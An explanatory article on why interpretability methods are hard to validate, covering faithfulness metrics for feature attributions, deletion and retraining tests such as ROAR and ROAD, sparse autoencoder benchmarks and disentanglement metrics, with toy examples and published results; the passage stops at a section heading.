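# How interpretability methods are validated by metrics their authors define

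## Why interpretability methods are scored by measures their authors choose

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it gave a particular output. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a network and produces a claim about one of these things. A metric is a rule for calculating a number from the claim and the network, meant to indicate how good the claim is. The people who propose a method usually also pick the metric used to evaluate it. They have little choice because no standard metric exists, but this practice makes published scores hard to compare.

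The claims take several forms. A feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its influence on the output. For a skin-cancer classifier, the highest scores might fall on a surgeon's pen marks rather than on the mole. A disentangled representation is an internal code in which separate numbers track separate properties of the data. In a network trained on pictures of simple shapes, one number would change with the colour and another with the position. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task, such as the components that let the language model GPT-2 finish "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. *Golden Gate Claude* describes one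 such item in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which was active whenever the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Other claims are explanations in words, such as the label "terms from contract law" that a language model might write for a dictionary item after reading the texts that activate it.

### The missing answer key

A prediction is easy to check against a label. If a photograph is labeled "frog" and a classifier answers "truck", the classifier is wrong, and a test set repeats this check on a few thousand examples. An explanation has no label to check it against. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) compares the two cases. Prediction error is the gap between the model's output and the label. Explanation error would be the gap between the explanation and the correct explanation, but for a neural network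 nobody has the correct explanation, which is what the method was meant to find.

Researchers can check a model's prediction, but they cannot check a method's explanation of that prediction, so they cannot check the score a metric gives the explanation either. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. Datasets in which experts have marked the important features do not solve the problem, because the model may have used something the experts did not mark. In practice, this leads to conflicting rankings. Hedström and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits pasted over photographs and applied three attribution methods to it. The simplest method, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, ranked first or last depending on the faithfulness metric.

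Asking people to judge explanations does not help, because their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this point, defining plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Someone who could tell that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human-written answer keys have a similar defect, since they record what the model should have looked at.

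Evidence that explanations help users does not show that they are faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they could use them to tell when the model was right, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The danger is clearest when an explanation has legal weight. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge who reads none. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

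Researchers are therefore left to test interpretations indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that authors, lacking a standard definition of faithfulness, introduce tests for properties they believe a good interpretation should have, and that these tests are often unique to one paper and inconsistent with those in others. They also found that the tests rest on a few unstated assumptions, for example that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, or that each part of an input contributes independently of the rest. Both assumptions can be wrong, since two networks can reach identical answers in different ways, and "not" changes the effect of the word after it. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers approach through different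 proxies.

### The choices inside a metric

The proxies differ in ways that one can write down. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, took eight published metrics for attributions and for selected sets of features and put them all in one form. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output in question on input $x$, say the probability it gives to "negative review", and let $e$ be the explanation. Then

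$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,].$$

Here $\nu$ fixes the comparisons: each comparison $\omega$ supplies an altered input $x'$ to set against $x$. The rule $\ell$ fixes which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, usually by taking the mean. (The form does not cover tests that alter or retrain the model itself.)

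An explanation that picks out the important words in a review can be tested in at least two ways. Comprehensiveness, a widely used metric, measures how much the model's score drops when those words are removed, and a large drop is favourable. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words are kept, and little or no drop is favourable. Both seem like reasonable interpretations of "these are the important words". The way results are aggregated can matter just as much. Explanation infidelity is the mean squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change that occurs, while faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the two. Attributions that are all exactly ten times too large would do badly on infidelity, but their faithfulness correlation would be unaffected.

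Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score, input and pair of explanations, the metrics disagree about which explanation is strictly more faithful. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing, using a toy model with four on/off features. The model's score is 20 with all four on, and switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity tests one feature at a time, while sufficiency keeps the two features with the highest attributions and comprehensiveness removes them.

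| Attributions to features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one metric. The one in the top row matches every single-feature drop perfectly but ranks last on the other two metrics, because features 1 and 2 matter a great deal when the other features are present and almost nothing without them. On their own, the two together give a score of 1. The example contains no noise, so better measurement would not remove the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that the setting in which an explanation is used can fill some of the gaps. Under the definition, though, a single contrived case is enough to establish non-equivalence,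 so the result leaves open how often two metrics conflict on real models.

### How far two rankings agree

For that, researchers use rank correlation, a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Suppose one metric puts four methods in the order A, B, C, D and another puts them in the order B, A, D, C. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d$ between each method's two positions:

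$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6.$$

Every method has moved by one place, so the four squared differences add up to 4. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs. The two metrics rank four of the six possible pairs in the same order (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) and two in the opposite order (A and B, C and D), which gives $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. The two coefficients differ for the same pair of rankings, so a Spearman value in one paper and a Kendall value in another are not directly comparable.

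The metrics rank different methods first despite a correlation of 0.6 between their rankings, and readers usually want to know which method is best. With only four methods, a correlation of 0.6 is also not hard to reach by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, five have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 with A, B, C, D, so a random order would reach that level about one time in five. The coefficient also doesn't show where in the ranking the disagreement falls. The orders B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C both score 0.8 against the original, though the first changes the winner and the second only swaps the bottom two.

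Agreement between metrics also depends on which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are compared. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the rankings that a set of SAE metrics produced. The Spearman correlation was 0.44 when the SAEs differed greatly in design, but 0.08, close to no relation, when they were variants of one design, as they are in most papers that propose an improvement.

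### Reliability, validity and discriminating power

A low correlation between two metrics shows that something is wrong, but not what. Distinguishing three properties helps identify the problem. The first two come from psychological testing.

Reliability means getting the same answer on repetition. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined scores for the labels that language models write for a model's internal features. It found that with one scoring method, called simulation, repeating the random draw produced feature rankings less consistent than chance. Validity means that a metric measures what it claims to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied the distinction to image attributions and repeated the standard warning that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Discriminating power is the ability to separate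 better and worse candidates by more than the metric's own noise. When Chanin trained four SAE variants three times each from different random starts, a different variant scored best each time on several metrics.

Anyone can test a metric's reliability without knowing the right answer, by running the metric again. Hedström and colleagues base MetaQuantus, their procedure for testing metrics, on this fact. Discriminating power is nearly as easy to test. Validity is harder to test without the right answer, because a metric can pass the other two tests and still be worthless. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's output could pass both. Testing validity directly requires a model whose true structure someone built in beforehand.

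Without direct proof, researchers look for indirect evidence that a metric is valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, lists several kinds, including convergent validity, which is agreement with other measurements of the same thing. Rank correlation between metrics is one example. It is fairly weak evidence when the metrics share a flaw. For instance, two metrics that both delete words will both give the model broken sentences unlike anything in its training data.

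### When the method optimises its own metric

Validity is hardest to judge when a method and its metric have the same objective. An SAE is the standard example. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the model's internal activity, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, $h$ holds the strengths of the dictionary items in use, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. Authors then commonly rank SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct the activity at a given level of sparsity. The training has already pushed towards the very quantity that later counts as success. This metric does well on the properties that are easy to test. In Chanin's audit no other metric separated SAEs as clearly and steadily as plain reconstruction error.

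Testing a method on a measure close to its training objective is not improper in itself. Ordinary classifiers are tested this way too, and an SAE that cannot reconstruct the activity is a poor description of it. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone who trusts a metric would not optimise it directly. For a film-review classifier, they searched for the word ranking with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the established attribution methods they tried, and 0.006 for a random ranking. Such a ranking could exploit quirks of the metric, but it held up fairly well on four metrics outside the search. It came first of six methods on one and third on two others, behind LIME and occlusion, which is guaranteed the top score on both by definition.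 On the fourth, the random ranking came first, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that metric. Optimising a metric is therefore defensible when the metric is close to what one wants and checks outside the objective support the result.

A top score alone is poor evidence for a method. Zhou and Shah observe that any method can be turned into a metric that it wins, by scoring explanations on how close they are to that method's output. They also point out that an explanation method has access to everything the metric uses, namely the input and the model, whereas a classifier never sees its test labels. This remains true on new data. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing the predictions or the explanations.

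Measures of sparsity and reconstruction don't test whether an SAE's dictionary items correspond to anything the model uses. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) regard the trade-off between the two as "necessary but not sufficient". In their extreme case, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active item per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table. Ordinary SAEs can have a milder form of the problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report SAEs that explain 99.96% of the variance in a model's activity. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, and the SAEs leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial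 activity built from features they had chosen. In the more realistic of two settings, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%.

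## Deletion, insertion and retraining tests for feature attribution

The obvious way to check a feature attribution is to remove the high-scoring pixels or words and see whether the model's output changes. Most faithfulness metrics for attributions are versions of this check. They differ in how much they remove at once, the order in which they remove it, and what they replace it with. These choices can move an attribution method from first place to last in a ranking.

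### The deletion curve

Tomsett and colleagues trace the test to a 2015 proposal for black-and-white images, where removing a pixel could simply mean flipping it. A later version applies to colour images.

1. Run the attribution method on an image and sort the pixels by score.
2. Replace the top pixel with a fill value, such as the average colour of the dataset, and run the model on the altered image. Record the probability it gives to the class it originally chose.
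3. Leave that pixel replaced, replace the next one on the list, and record again. Continue for $L$ steps.
4. Average the drops in probability over the steps, and then over all images.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $s$ is the model's score for the output in question, the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

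where the angle brackets stand for the mean over images. Researchers call this order "most relevant first" (MoRF). A large area is good, since removing important pixels should hurt quickly. In the opposite order, "least relevant first" (LeRF), the output should hold up for as long as possible, so a small area is good. An insertion test starts from a blank input and puts the features back, most relevant first, and a fast rise is good. If it runs until every feature is back, it passes through exactly the same altered inputs as LeRF deletion, only backwards, so insertion and LeRF deletion rank methods identically.

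The test has spread well beyond images, sometimes awkwardly. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied it to 32 tables of data. The software library they used was built for images, so they reshaped each row into image format and treated each column as a pixel.

### Removing a feature that has a substitute

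Some explanations give no scores and just select a set of features, called a rationale. Write $x_r$ for the input with only the rationale $r$ kept, and $x_{\setminus r}$ for the input with the rationale removed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which the previous section described in words, are then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus r}).$$

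As before, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good.

A model with three on/off features is enough to set them against each other. Let

$$s = 0.6\cdot\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\cdot x_3,$$

with the input (1, 1, 1), and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. The full input scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Score with only it kept | Score with it removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
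|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

On sufficiency, $x_1$ is a better one-feature rationale than $x_3$. On comprehensiveness it is worse, and in fact looks worthless. The cause is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant. The maximum needs only one of them, so $x_1$ can carry the output alone and yet nobody misses it when it goes. Allowing two features does not help: sufficiency favours $x_1$ with $x_3$, and comprehensiveness favours $x_1$ with $x_2$. A film review that contains both "dreadful" and "awful" has the same structure. (The conflict in the previous section's toy model, the one behind the proof of rank-non-equivalence, came from features that matter only in combination. Substitutes produce it just as well.)

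Deletion curves have the same problem. There are three essentially different ways to rank these features, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable. With $L = 3$, the rankings $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $x_3, x_1, x_2$ both have an AOPC of 0.375, whether one removes the most relevant features first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF). The ranking $x_1, x_3, x_2$ has an AOPC of 0.3 in both orders, so it is the worst of the three under MoRF, where large is good, and the best under LeRF, where small is good. It puts one of the two interchangeable features first and the other last, which helps in finding the shortest input that still gives the answer but not in destroying the answer quickly.

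Infidelity, the squared-error metric from the previous section, applies to attributions with actual numbers:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top e - \big(s(x) - s(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $I^\top e$ is the drop that the attributions $e$ predict for it, and the bracket after the minus sign holds the drop that occurs. The choice of changes can alone determine which of two attributions scores better. For the toy model, one attribution splits the credit evenly, (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players and the basis of the popular method SHAP, give the same split. Another attribution, (0, 0, 0.3), lists the drop from removing each feature on its own. If $I$ removes one feature at a time, the even split has an infidelity of 0.06 and the other attribution has a perfect 0. If $I$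 removes every possible combination of features equally often, the even split has about 0.05 and the other about 0.10.

### What to put in the gap

The formulas so far assume that "removed" is a well-defined state, as it is for three on/off features. But a classifier trained on photographs needs a value for every pixel, so every test has to replace the removed pixels with something, such as grey or random colours. This produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. If the model's confidence then falls, it may have fallen because the pixels were important or just because the picture looks strange.

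A fill can also fail to remove what it covers. Tomsett and colleagues point out that painting the average colour along an edge leaves an edge there, with a different contrast. In text, one can replace a word with a padding symbol, the placeholder that the model learned to treat as a hidden word, or a row of zeros. In *DocXEval*, a study of models that read scanned documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) replaced random portions of the input, from 10% to 80%, with each candidate fill and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reason that every fill removes the same information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the fill being unfamiliar to the model. This rule is sensible, but a fill that leaves an edge half visible would also reduce accuracy only a little.

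In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied four attribution methods to all 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. They scored the maps with AOPC in both orders, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also measured faithfulness, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop from replacing that pixel alone. They computed every score twice, once with the dataset's average colour as the fill and once with random colours.

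Under MoRF, the top-ranked method depended on the fill. Gradient times input (the gradient at each pixel multiplied by the pixel's value) came first with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. Switching to LeRF changed the ranking more, with gradient times input last and the edge detector among the top two. Part of the reason is that edge detectors give low scores to large plain areas, and painting a plain area with the average colour removes little information. Negative scores also contributed, because SHAP and gradient times input use them to mark pixels as evidence against the class, and LeRF deletion removes those pixels first. Both methods did worse than a random order on images where the model was already almost certain, but better than random on the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 0.8.

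They also asked whether a metric ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. For this they used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, with each image in the role of a rater:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ the disagreement one would expect by chance. A value of 1 means identical rankings on every image, and 0 means that the rankings might as well be random. Researchers customarily treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for MoRF with the average colour and all 100 removals. Even that owed something to the edge detector, which this metric put near the bottom on image after image. Without it the figure was 0.37, and with random colours as well it was 0.13.

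These numbers come from a single small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as a demonstration that the metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. A low alpha could also mean that some attribution methods really are better on some images than on others, rather than that the metric is noisy. Either way, the method with the best average score over a dataset may well not have the best score on the particular image a user is examining.

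### Retraining, and what the mask gives away

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training a network on them. It computes an attribution map for every training and test image and paints over the highest-scoring pixels (say, the top 30%). It then trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has seen many grey patches during training, they should no longer confuse it. If accuracy still falls a long way, the missing pixels must have contained the evidence for the correct class.

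ROAR takes far more compute than a deletion curve, because each method and each percentage of features removed needs its own training run. It scores an attribution method over a whole dataset and cannot score a single explanation. Unlike a deletion test, it also evaluates retrained models instead of the model being explained, and a retrained model can learn to rely on different features. In the toy model above, a network trained without $x_1$ can use $x_2$ instead.

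The best-known objection is that the pattern of removed pixels itself carries information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, consider a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. A reasonable attribution method marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a grey patch. The retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the patch. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the method scores very poorly even though it identified exactly the right pixels.

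To make this precise they use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the map of which pixels are gone) and $x'$ the image after filling. What a retrained network can achieve depends on $I(x';C)$, and this breaks up as

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

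The test is meant to measure only the feature information, which is the information the surviving pixels provide about the class once the mask is known. The mask information is what the shape of the removed region reveals about the class. The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the filled image. When the fill is a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information leaks into the test result.

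In the left-or-right task, suppose the background carries no information about the class and each class is equally common. The feature information is then 0 bits and the mask information is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. An ideal fill would make the hole undetectable, so the mask would give someone looking at the picture new information. The mitigator would then be 1 bit and the outcome would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as it should be.

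Masks also leak a lot of class information on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They trained a second small network to identify which pixels had been filled in, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour.

This also helps explain why the two removal orders produce contradictory rankings. High accuracy after retraining counts against a method under MoRF and in its favour under LeRF, so a leaky mask lowers the method's rank in the first and raises it in the second. The mask that did best on its own came from integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), averaged over noisy copies of the image. Of the four variants of integrated gradients that Rong and colleagues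 plotted, this one ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF.

### A less visible fill

Their remedy, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), changes the fill so that the hole is hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so ROAD solves them together. It adds a little random noise to keep a network from detecting the averages. The filled images look fairly natural, so ROAD runs the original model on them without retraining. Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR on the same hardware.

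Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under each combination of order, fill and retraining, and calculated the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

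Since only the fill differs between the columns, this is good evidence that the fill caused much of the contradiction. It also makes retraining look unnecessary, at least for ranking methods. Rong and colleagues do not expect the remaining gap between MoRF and LeRF to close entirely, and they doubt that it should, because a method may be good at identifying irrelevant pixels but only fair at identifying relevant ones. The toy model supports this view, since the two orders still give different results there even though it has no images, holes or leak.

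*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rankings of attribution methods agree across classifiers and datasets, which is a harder standard than agreement between removal orders on one dataset. The study used ordinary deletion to rank eight methods in 26 settings, which combined six image classifiers, four datasets and two removal orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). It called two rankings strongly correlated if their correlation coefficient was above 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the classifier changed, and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. MoRF and LeRF rankings were not strongly correlated in any of nine settings. Rankings for a given network were almost the same at training epochs 100, 150 and 200.

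Replacing ordinary deletion with ROAD also produced no strong correlation between any two of the four settings they tried. This conflicts less with Rong and colleagues' result than it seems to, since their 0.61 would also have fallen short of the 0.8 threshold. A ranking that changes with the classifier doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the metric, because an attribution method may suit one network better than another. Pereira and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion on tabular data, where the quality scores depended mainly on the dataset and had no consistent link to how well the model predicted. A ranking from a single network and dataset should therefore not be read as a ranking of the methods in general.

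Song, Cha and Seo (2026) report a more damaging result for the whole family of tests in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred finished attribution maps without using the model, the image or the label. This blurring cannot add information about the model, because of the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that no processing of a signal can add information about its source. Yet in 81 comparisons across three datasets, one kind of blur improved the ROAR score 76 times and another 74 times. The same blurs improved the ROAD score 78 and 76 times, respectively.

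The likely reason is the shape of the erased area. Song and colleagues erased half of each picture in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, without using any information from the model. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. Solid gaps hide more of the image's content than scattered ones, which gives an advantage to methods that produce smooth, blob-like maps. Across the attribution methods, a simple measure of how jagged the maps were accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy.

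They also constructed a case in which an attribution's score does not depend on the model it explains. Suppose the input is two random bits, the label always equals the first, and a model may rely on either one. A faithful attribution identifies whichever bit the model uses. If the model uses the second bit, ROAR removes that bit, but the retrained model can still predict the label from the first, so the faithful attribution scores badly. An attribution that always selects the first bit, regardless of the model, gets a perfect score.

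Some of the 76 improvements could still be real, because raw gradients are noisy and smoothing may put the pixels in a better order without adding any information. The theorem limits what anyone could recover from a map in principle, while a deletion test uses only the order of the pixels. The random rectangles cannot be real improvements in this sense, and they show how large the effect of shape alone can get. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the jaggedness of the maps next to the ROAR score, rather than giving up ROAR.

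### Which metrics agree in 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, Saifullah and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets of scanned documents. They scored the results with 17 metrics, nine of which they treat as tests of faithfulness, and correlated the rankings.

Five of the nine correlate strongly with one another:

- AOPC under MoRF
- the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves
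- the correlation between each feature's attribution and the drop from removing it alone (the faithfulness of Tomsett and colleagues)
- faithfulness correlation, which does the same for random groups of features
- a version of sufficiency that adds features back one by one, and so amounts to an insertion test

Using groups of 20%, 40% or 60% of the features made little difference to faithfulness correlation. A sixth metric, Sensitivity-N, correlates with the other five at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity, which checks whether the output always rises as features are restored, do not correlate with any other metric.

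Monotonicity fails because it gives 1 for a curve that never dips and 0 for any other. With hundreds of features, nearly every curve dips somewhere, so nearly every explanation gets 0. For infidelity, as in the toy model, the choice of how to change the input matters more than the rest of the formula. Sensitivity-N is infidelity with a different choice of $I$, and it replaces random groups of words or image patches with the fill. The infidelity in this study replaces the input with a noisy version of the blank baseline, and it gave almost the same score to nearly every method.

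These results are much more encouraging than those from 2019, partly because of the study's design. All five agreeing metrics used the same fill, which Saifullah and colleagues had selected with care, and the same division of the input into whole words and patches. This removes the differences that caused problems for Tomsett and colleagues, but a flaw in the fill would affect every metric at once and leave the agreement intact. The 13 methods also range from very crude to fairly sophisticated, and metrics agree more easily when methods differ that much. Occlusion ranked highest overall on faithfulness, and it closely resembles the tests because it scores features by covering them and observing how the output changes.

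Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, looked for a test unlike deletion. They argue that if an explanation describes how each feature affects the output, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the effect of each possible value. For each new case, they read the effects from the curves and add them up. They then measure how closely the sums match the model's predictions on data not used to produce the explanation. The only other thing they fit is a constant.

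They compared this score with five established metrics on 13 tabular datasets and four kinds of model. The metrics were faithfulness correlation, infidelity, max-sensitivity (how much an explanation can change when the input moves slightly), and complexity and sparseness, which both measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. The first two columns below show rank correlations with the new score, first over all results together and then among the four explanation methods for one model and one split of the data. The last two show how often, in a different experiment, each metric gave an intact explanation a better score than a version Selbæk and Hammer had deliberately damaged, where guessing would give 0.5.

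| Metric | Correlation, all results | Correlation, same model and data | Intact beats slightly noisy | Intact beats shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.24 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sparseness | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's score | – | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |

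The correlations measure how well each of the five metrics agrees with the new score, and don't directly measure how well the five agree with each other. Faithfulness correlation does well both here and in the document study, which used very different data. Infidelity's performance depends on how the results are pooled. Among rival explanations of the same model, which is the comparison a person choosing a method faces, its correlation is 0.43, nearly as high as that of faithfulness correlation. Over all the results together it is 0.12, which by itself would suggest that the metric is useless.

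The damage experiment is the more informative of the two because a deliberately spoiled explanation is known to be worse than the original. Shuffling assigns each curve's effects to the wrong feature values, so a high income might get the effect that belongs to a low one. The shuffled version got the better infidelity score about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the fact that shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the effects, and small random changes to the input mostly test sizes. Sparseness and complexity scored below chance on every kind of damage. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated, and both metrics score that as an improvement. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but evaluation suites often report them in the same table as metrics that are.

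Selbæk and Hammer's own score did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and they do not claim it is better. The experiment also favors their score, since they damaged the curves it is calculated from. Their more useful result is a proof that when features are statistically independent, the sum of partial dependence curves (the model's average output as one feature varies) is the best possible summary of this additive kind. As expected, SHAP trailed partial dependence on five artificial datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 in explained variance. On the 13 real datasets, where features overlap, SHAP led by 0.096. Which method does better therefore depends on how much the features duplicate one another.

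Max-sensitivity detected damaged explanations nearly as well as the best metrics, but it has almost no correlation with the new score across real methods. It measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Noise and shuffling both make the curves jagged, and jagged explanations change a lot under small input changes. An explanation that was wrong in the same way for every input would get a perfect max-sensitivity score.

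## Metrics for disentangled representations

Unlike researchers who evaluate feature attributions, those who study disentangled representations usually have the correct explanation to compare against, because they generate the data themselves. In dSprites, a standard set of images of simple shapes, a program draws each picture from five factors: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. A network learns to turn each picture into a code, a short list of numbers (its dimensions), without access to the factors. The code is disentangled if each dimension represents one factor, which researchers check by comparing the code with the factors used to draw each picture.

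Disentanglement metrics disagree because "disentangled" has no single definition. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) separate three properties that people want from a code. Modularity means each dimension depends on at most one factor. Compactness means each factor occupies as few dimensions as possible, ideally one. Explicitness means one can predict the factors from the code. A code can have any one of these properties without having all three, and the metrics give them different weights.

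Researchers also tend to publish these metrics together with a new method. Most methods in this field are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a code and rebuilds the input from it, with a penalty on how much information the code holds. Higgins and colleagues published the BetaVAE score in 2017 along with β-VAE, which strengthens that penalty by a factor β. Kim and Mnih published the FactorVAE score with FactorVAE, and Kumar and colleagues published the SAP score with DIP-VAE. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced both the mutual information gap and β-TCVAE. Carbonneau and colleagues remark that authors often propose a metric with their method to show benefits that existing metrics miss.

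### How the six common metrics work

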